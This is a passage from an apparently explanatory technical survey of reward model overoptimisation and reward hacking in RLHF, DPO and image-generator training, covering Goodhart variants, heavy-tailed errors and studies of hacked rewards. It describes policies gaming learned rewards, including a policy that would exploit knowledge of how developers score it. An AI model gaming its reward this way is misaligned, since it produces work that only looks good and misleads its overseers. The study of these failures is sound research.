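Best-of-n sampling overoptimises even though it uses no gradients, so the unreliable gradients of learned models cannot be the only cause. Errors in the reward model's scores are enough to cause overoptimisation. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its top score to one reply in a thousand. The highest-scoring of 10 samples will be such a reply about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 will be one about 63% of the time.

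One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado whose winds are full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on individual prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

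Wang and colleagues cite later work which found that, for a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods, quality inevitably improves and then declines. This cannot be true for every kind of error, because Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly.

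Reinforcement learning and best-of-n are hard to compare by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement or decline in quality. Some of that movement has no effect on the score, because a policy can change its wording without changing its reward. The methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

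### Methods that train no separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It rests on the earlier formula for the policy that maximises the standard objective. Solving that formula for the reward, with β again the penalty coefficient, gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

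The constant cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the policy's weights directly. The policy then contains its own reward model, in which a reply has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that train no separate reward model. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the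 reference summary, and they used this win rate in place of the gold score.

As the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. A length correction, which discourages the policy from writing longer summaries, did not remove the decline.

Larger models overoptimised less here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and its quality began to decline almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, because in DPO the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network. A larger policy therefore also means a larger reward model, which had helped in the earlier experiment too.

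Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

These methods don't use a reward model to score new outputs during training, so the cause must differ somewhat from the one in ordinary RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the comparisons constrain the trained policy too little. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible replies, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. That condition holds if the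 trained policy produces each half the time, but also if it produces each 5% of the time and reply C, which nobody has judged, the other 90%.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found clean trends for reward model size but not for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) filled this gap with a theoretical limit and a larger version of the experiment.

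Their model treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of possible replies. Each reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each reply is suitable with probability p, which is a crude way of expressing how far comparisons made on one prompt are useful for another. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies, picked without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. The policy may use these comparisons, but its KL divergence from a base policy that ignores rewards must not exceed K. The average improvement over the base policy is then at most

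σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the proof's two limits comes from the divergence. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen reply is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality shows that a policy whose divergence from the base policy is K nats can raise the mean reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh had already derived the same limit for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. For a given K, the limit depends only on how rewards are distributed under the base policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

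The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other replies, so choosing one of them yields an average reward. At best, then, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)).

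Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer with a budget of M comparisons can get close to this limit. One way is to compare every pair among about √(2M) replies, which gives their complete ranking. For large budgets, this achieves a gain of at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the limit. Random errors in the labels do not change this result as long as the noise level stays fixed and M is large enough.

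If data is the constraint, having ten times as many comparisons adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the logarithm. The limits below assume σ = 1 and p = 0.01.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

The first tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by 20% and the second by 14%. Doubling the limit for 100,000 comparisons would take about 800 trillion comparisons. If the policy may move only 5 nats, that cap on divergence is the tighter constraint in all three rows, so extra comparisons do not raise the limit.

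The formula also suggests how the divergence budget K should grow with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K at the same rate as log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can't set the budget itself, but under it ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, or ten times as many replies in best-of-n sampling.

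The theory does not predict this fall in quality. In the construction that approaches the limit, the proxy scores each reply at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a proxy can't lower the average true reward, so the gain would level off. With an actual reward model, quality can fall because the model scores some replies higher than the evidence justifies.

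Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare pairs of replies that a smaller language model had written to 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. With 300 pairs per prompt, this gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and came from a different model family. The researchers trained each size on ten amounts of data, starting at 600 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach at any n. They repeated this with "tilting", which reweights the same replies in proportion to e^(score/β) and so approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

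Next they fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to these peaks. The table shows the share of the variation each curve explained in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy size, labels, method | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
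| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to √M. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons yields about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, although the added comparisons make up 90% of the data.

The evidence for the square root specifically is weaker. A plain logarithm fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact labels, and almost as well in every other case. The difference between the two fits was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. Because a and b are free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve, not the size of the theoretical limit.

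Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered all 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also identified each peak in hindsight from the gold model's scores, so a developer without a gold model could not locate it. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts they checked. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

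### What a gold reward model cannot show

An experiment with a gold reward model measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention labellers who choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, such as a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball. If the gold model has learned the labellers' mistake, a policy that exploits it gets a high gold score, which the experiment records as an improvement.

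The riddle about holes and water seems to contain a case of this. Out of 30,000 samples, the proxy gave its highest score to a definition of a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though most people would presumably rank them the other way round.

Two reward models are also likely to resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for both the gold model and the proxies, and they note that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to real settings. Errors the models share do not show up as overoptimisation, so quality as judged by people could peak earlier than the curves suggest. Using different model families, as Aouad and colleagues did, should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because both models may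 have learned from similar text.

The gold score may be least reliable for heavily optimised policies, where the experiments depend on it most. These policies produce unusual replies, and the gold model extrapolates when it scores them, just as the proxy does.

The labels are also unrealistic. Gao and colleagues' gold model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels are closer to human judgements, but they add independent random errors rather than the biases that people share. The 2020 summaries provide much less detail, but they remain important because people judged them and the quality still rose and then fell.

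## Why is test accuracy a poor guide to a reward model under optimisation?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its test accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. This measure counts every test pair equally and ignores how far apart the two scores are. Optimisation, however, favours the outputs with the highest scores, which may be rare or missing in the test set, and the size of each update depends on the gaps between scores.

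### Selecting for noise

For one kind of error, test accuracy is a good guide. Suppose the proxy reward U is the true reward V plus noise X, where V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Let

k = variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X).

The covariance of V − kU with U is the variance of V minus k times the variance of U, which is zero. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so V − kU averages zero whatever the value of U. Therefore

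average true reward, given a proxy reward of u = k · u.

If V and X have equal variances, k is one half. An output that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are expected noise. If both variances are 1, the best of 10 samples has an average proxy reward of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, whereas selecting on the true reward would give 3.24.

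In this model, test accuracy determines k. The chance that the proxy ranks two random outputs correctly is ½ + arcsin(√k)/π. An accuracy of 65% means that about 21% of the apparent gain is real, 75% means half, and 85% means 79%. (This is accuracy at identifying the truly better output. Accuracy at predicting noisy human labels would be lower.)

Since k is positive, the model predicts that the true reward will fall short of the proxy but still rise whenever the proxy does. It therefore can't explain why measured quality eventually fell. Gao and colleagues also concluded from their own curves that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of error was present.

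### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise just described. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the noise model, the correction multiplies each score by k. This makes the forecast of the gain unbiased, but the developer still selects the same outputs because the ranking doesn't change. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

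Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. Suppose the true reward of a reply x hundred words long is 2x − 0.25x², and labellers saw only replies of up to 200 words. A straight line fitted to the true reward over that range is about 1.5x + 0.17. The line stays within 0.17 of the true reward there and ranks every pair of those replies correctly, so its test accuracy is 100%.

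| Length of reply | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 400 words | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 800 words | 12.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 words | 15.2 | −5.0 |

Here the true reward rises and then falls, as in the experiments, and no noise is involved. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version "model insufficiency", because the fitted formula was too simple. In another version, the relationship changes outside the observed range. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed correctly up to its design limit and read too low above it.

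Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, but the pupils know no more than before. Similarly, longer answers may have scored well with a reward model because they usually contained more information. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy would count as such a party only if it had goals of its own and acted on knowledge of how developers score it.

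These kinds often occur together, and a curve of falling quality does not show which are present. Wang and colleagues favour the extremal explanation for language models. They argue that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. Test pairs from the same source as the training data would not reveal this problem.

### Heavy-tailed errors

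Independent noise can also cause a decline if extreme values are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference cannot have a noticeably higher true reward.

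The proof constructs such a policy by taking all outputs that score above a threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. As t increases, the changed outputs become rarer and, because the tail is heavy, the divergence shrinks towards zero.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1 and is independent of the true reward. With c = 5, the policy produces the high-error outputs with probability 5/t.

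| Threshold t | Share of high-error outputs, before | Share of high-error outputs, after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 5% | 9.9 | 0.26 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0.038 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.05% | 10.0 | 0.005 nats |

In every row, the average true reward is the same as under the reference policy. If the proxy reward were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.005 nats could raise its average by at most 0.1.

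The result is different when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy that is the sum of true reward and error, where the two are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. As a developer weakens the KL penalty towards zero, the true reward of the policy that maximises the penalised objective grows without limit. The optimistic conclusion of the normal model therefore also holds for many other distributions.

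The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with a high penalised score exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Other policies also have a high penalised score, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy reward and the divergence would grow during training. They consider the danger greater when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its score with the least divergence by producing rare outputs that the reward model enormously overrates.

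To check whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, researchers examined two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

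Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. Changing the chat model to produce it 1% of the time would create a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

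This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that these two models do not have heavy-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the tests measured the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues say that heavy-tailed errors would be unusual when the scores are light-tailed.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true reward, because outputs with large positive errors may also tend to be poor. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, had heavy-tailed errors.

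An example adapted from theirs shows how much it matters whether the error is independent of the true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. The table gives the average true reward of the outputs that remain when a developer discards those below a minimum proxy reward. For comparison, it includes two errors that are independent of the true reward, each with a variance of 3. One is normal and the other is heavy-tailed (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

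| Minimum proxy reward | Independent normal error | Independent heavy-tailed error | Error only on middling outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

As optimisation increases, quality keeps rising if the error is normally distributed. If the error is heavy-tailed, quality peaks and then falls back towards zero, because an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error. Kwa and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly shows that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true reward, a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true reward among the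 top-scoring outputs.

In the last column, quality falls by more than half although the error is light-tailed and unbiased. A score of 4 is far more likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error than from an excellent one. The eventual average in Kwa and colleagues' example is 1, not zero as they state, because the better middling outputs need a slightly smaller error to reach the minimum score, and this matters more as the minimum rises. Their main point still holds, since the average stays bounded even though the true reward has no upper limit.

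### Low test error and high regret

A reward model's low average error on test data does not guarantee that a policy optimised against it will have low regret, even with a KL penalty. Regret is the difference between the policy's true reward and that of the best available policy.

Suppose the reference policy produces a certain bad reply once in 100,000 times. This reply is 5 points worse than the other replies, which are all equally good, but the reward model scores it 10 points higher. If the test data come from the reference policy and the reward model makes no other error, its average error is 0.00015 points. A test set of 10,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not containing the bad reply.

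Without a penalty, the policy with the highest proxy reward always produces the bad reply and has a regret of 5. With a penalty coefficient of β, optimising the standard objective multiplies the odds of the bad reply by e^(10/β).

| Penalty coefficient β | Probability of the bad reply | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 5.0 |

Halving the coefficient twice turns a negligible problem into a complete failure, while the reward model and its test error stay the same.

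A small enough test error does limit regret. If every output has a probability of at least m in the test data, an average error of ε means no single error exceeds ε/m. The policy that maximises the proxy then has a regret of at most 2ε/m, because the proxy can overrate its output by ε/m and underrate the best one by the same amount. For text, m is far too small for this limit to help. If each token in a 100-token reply has a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 10^−30.

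### How demanding is an unhackable proxy?

A stronger guarantee would be that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, a proxy with this guarantee must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The core of the argument is simple if a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. A developer can mix these two by following the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture with 30% of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with 50%. A mixture with 40% then has a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy reward, so the two rewards rank this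 pair in opposite orders. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same restriction applies even if we consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. A non-trivial unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist only for a finite set of policies, and even then a small change in the true reward can make a proxy hackable. In their cleaning-robot example, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the third room is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning the other two, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy scores the two rooms higher.

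### Do the worst cases happen in practice?

These theorems show that reward hacking can happen but not how often it does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Some of the reversals their definition counts involve policies that training is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a policy that solves climate change. They cite experiments with deliberately flawed proxies in which reward hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings.

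The policy also has to find the bad reply in the regret example, because it learns only from outputs it samples. In a run of a million samples, a reply with an initial probability of one in 100,000 would appear about ten times at that rate, but one specific text of several hundred words would probably never appear. Errors shared by many replies are therefore more dangerous than isolated ones, because the policy samples such replies from the start.

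Test performance can be informative when reward models are similar. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Their results with best-of-1,000 sampling weakly supported this. All their reward models came from one family and were trained on the same kind of comparisons, so the result may not hold for models trained on other kinds of data.

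Less demanding definitions of reward hacking also make guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and proves that, after its method repairs a proxy, the optimised policy gets at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

### When an accurate reward model barely trains the policy

A reward model may also rank every pair correctly and still be almost useless for training, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues studied this through reward variance, the variance of the scores across outputs that the policy produces for the same prompt. This variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

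As an example, suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad reply to each prompt, at first with equal probability. An accurate reward model always scores the good reply higher, but only by 0.01. A less accurate one separates the replies by a full point but ranks them the wrong way round for a quarter of the prompts. The gradient for the logit that controls the choice is

p · (1 − p) · (difference in score),

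where p is the probability of the good reply. The less accurate model's gradient is therefore 100 times as large at first. By the time it has raised p to 90% on the prompts it ranks correctly, p has fallen to 10% on the rest, so the policy gives good replies 70% of the time overall. After the same amount of training with the accurate model, it gives them only 51% of the time. With unlimited training the order reverses, because the accurate model approaches 100% and the other approaches 75%.

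The theorem extends this to language models and many outputs. If the reward model's scores have low variance under the initial policy, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether proxy or true, is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For simplified policies that store a separate number for each output, the researchers also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Which of two reward models trains a policy faster can also depend on the initial policy.

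Multiplying all the scores by a constant would increase their variance without making the reward model more informative, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale in their experiments. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the gap of 0.01 in the example, along with any fitting errors of that size.

The experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, and an open reward model as the gold reward model. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixes of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth ranked every pair as the gold model did, but its scores were compressed.

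| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of the gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

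The compressed copy raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even did better than training directly on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one pass, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy over both kinds of output had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only about half a dozen reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

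The five ordinary proxies provide more practical evidence against relying on a standard test set. The one trained only on other models' outputs was the most accurate of the five on such outputs (76.2%) but the least accurate on the outputs it would score during policy training (58.7%). The researchers found that reward models with this pattern trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

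High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy. But that model was inaccurate, and the rise did not carry over to the gold score. The most accurate model was not always the best, and the best model differed between policies.

How much the gaps between scores matter also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however close together the scores are. The best reward model for selecting among finished replies can therefore be a poor one for training the policy that writes them.

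## Is it riskier to follow the reward model's own gradient?

A learned reward model's slope can be badly wrong even where its scores are accurate, so the pathwise gradient, which follows that slope, might lead to reward hacking sooner than methods that use only the scores. There is little evidence on this from text models, but developers train image generators both ways.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

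Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix real images with random noise:

noisy image = √s · image + √(1 − s) · noise,

where s is 1 for a clean image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, the value of s and a text prompt.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works towards s = 1 in steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the formula gives an estimate of the clean image. The program then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise again, using a slightly larger s. For example, suppose one pixel has the value 1.2 at s = 0.25, and the network predicts noise of 0.8. The estimate for the clean pixel is (1.2 − 0.87 · 0.8) / 0.5, or 1.01. If the next s is 0.36, the pixel's new value is 0.6 · 1.01 + 0.8 · 0.8, or 1.25.

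Many experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that researchers often run with 50 such steps. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder converts to pixels at the end.

### Sending the reward gradient back through the steps

In this form of sampling, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, so the final image is a smooth function of that noise and the network's weights, as the pathwise gradient requires. Backpropagation carries the reward model's gradient from the final image through the denoising steps in reverse order, as the adjoint does in a simulator. Every step uses the same network, so the gradient for the weights is the sum of the contributions from all the steps.

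The backward pass uses the network's intermediate results from every step, so storing them for 50 steps takes about 50 times as much memory as for one. A program can store only the input to each step and recompute the rest, but this takes extra time. The gradient can also explode, as it can in a long simulation.

The early methods avoided both problems by backpropagating through only part of the process. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, describe three methods from 2023 and a successor from 2024:

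- ReFL runs most of the steps without tracking gradients. At a random point in the last quarter of the process, it jumps straight to the network's estimate of the clean image, scores that, and backpropagates through this single prediction.
- DRaFT-K completes all the steps but backpropagates through only the last K, often just one.
- AlignProp does the same with a new random K for each update.
- DRTune tracks gradients in one step out of ten, spread evenly over the process, and ends with the same kind of jump as ReFL.

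Truncation biases the gradient, because it ignores how the weights affected the image during the other steps, and it may also shift training towards fine detail. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that an image's main structure is already largely fixed when the late steps begin, and that optimising a preference score during those steps mostly amplifies local details and risks overfitting. If so, a gradient from the last step alone would reflect texture and colour more than composition. The effect on the finished images is harder to predict, because changing the shared weights alters the early steps too.

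### Training on scores alone

Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), also from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action. Its sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the next noisy image comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network. Because the density of that distribution is known, the program can compute the gradient of each step's log-probability and multiply it by the final image's score, much as REINFORCE does with the tokens of a reply. This calculation treats the noisy images as fixed data, so it involves no long product of slopes that could explode.

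As with text, the score can come from a non-differentiable source, such as an object detector or a program that reads the text in an image and compares it with the prompt. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, generate a group of images for each prompt and calculate advantages as GRPO does for text.

These methods have a credit-assignment problem, because one score for the finished image applies to all the steps that produced it. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, train a critic that predicts the final reward from the noisy image at each step. Yan and colleagues reward early steps for moving away from the starting noise, middle steps for the preference score and variety, and late steps for staying close to the image the original model would have made.

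### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trace the claim about gradients to a 2024 paper on large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models, which hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. Kim and Sim make a similar argument by comparing reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier mislabel an image.

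These attacks work because an image contains so many numbers. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00001. If an attacker changes all of them by that amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.009. If every change follows the gradient, the effects add up to 7.9. A method that uses only scores would have to find this direction from random variations that barely change the score.

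The comparison with an attack is limited because an attacker adjusts a single image, whereas training adjusts weights that produce every image. A pattern that fools the reward model on one image has little effect on training unless similar patterns raise the score for many prompts. Gradients computed through the reward model also have the same average as gradients estimated from its scores alone, wherever both are unbiased, so training on scores alone should eventually exploit the same errors, only more slowly.

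A fair test would therefore compare the two methods at the same proxy reward. Comparing them after the same number of updates could make the pathwise gradient look worse only because it had raised the proxy reward further.

### Reward hacking without the reward gradient

Hong and colleagues show that image generators can hack rewards without access to the reward model's gradient. They used reinforcement learning on reward scores to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens rather than by diffusion. Three runs each used a single reward: HPS, a learned model of human preference; an object detector; or a multimodal language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

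Training usually improved the qualities a reward measured and often made others worse. The run with HPS raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for matching the prompt, and its results began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or the language model had the opposite effect on the two scores.

The images show what each reward missed. HPS led to glaring, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds. The detector and the language model led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All four runs produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

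Researchers have seen similar problems in diffusion models trained on scores. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, rewarded a model for rendering text correctly and got noisy, unrealistic shopfronts with blurred backgrounds. Liang and colleagues used GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Their model often drew the objects correctly but left out the background. When they used preference rewards instead, its images converged on a few styles and colours.

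To find out why rewards tolerate structural errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, one image had visible artefacts and the other did not. They counted how often each reward gave the clean image the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

| Reward | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Language model judging the match with the prompt | 56% | 149 |
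| Object detector | 58% | 143 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the detector gave both images the same score in most pairs. If a reward model hardly reacts to an extra arm, a generator can drift towards drawing extra arms while it improves something else, without finding a precise pattern of pixels. Both kinds of gradient should be vulnerable to such broad errors.

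Despite the artefacts, all four runs made images from the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro more realistic, raising its score from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48 on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o. The clearest case of hacking was the 7-billion-parameter version trained on HPS, whose aesthetics score rose from 0.55 to 0.65 while its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

### Comparisons at the same proxy reward

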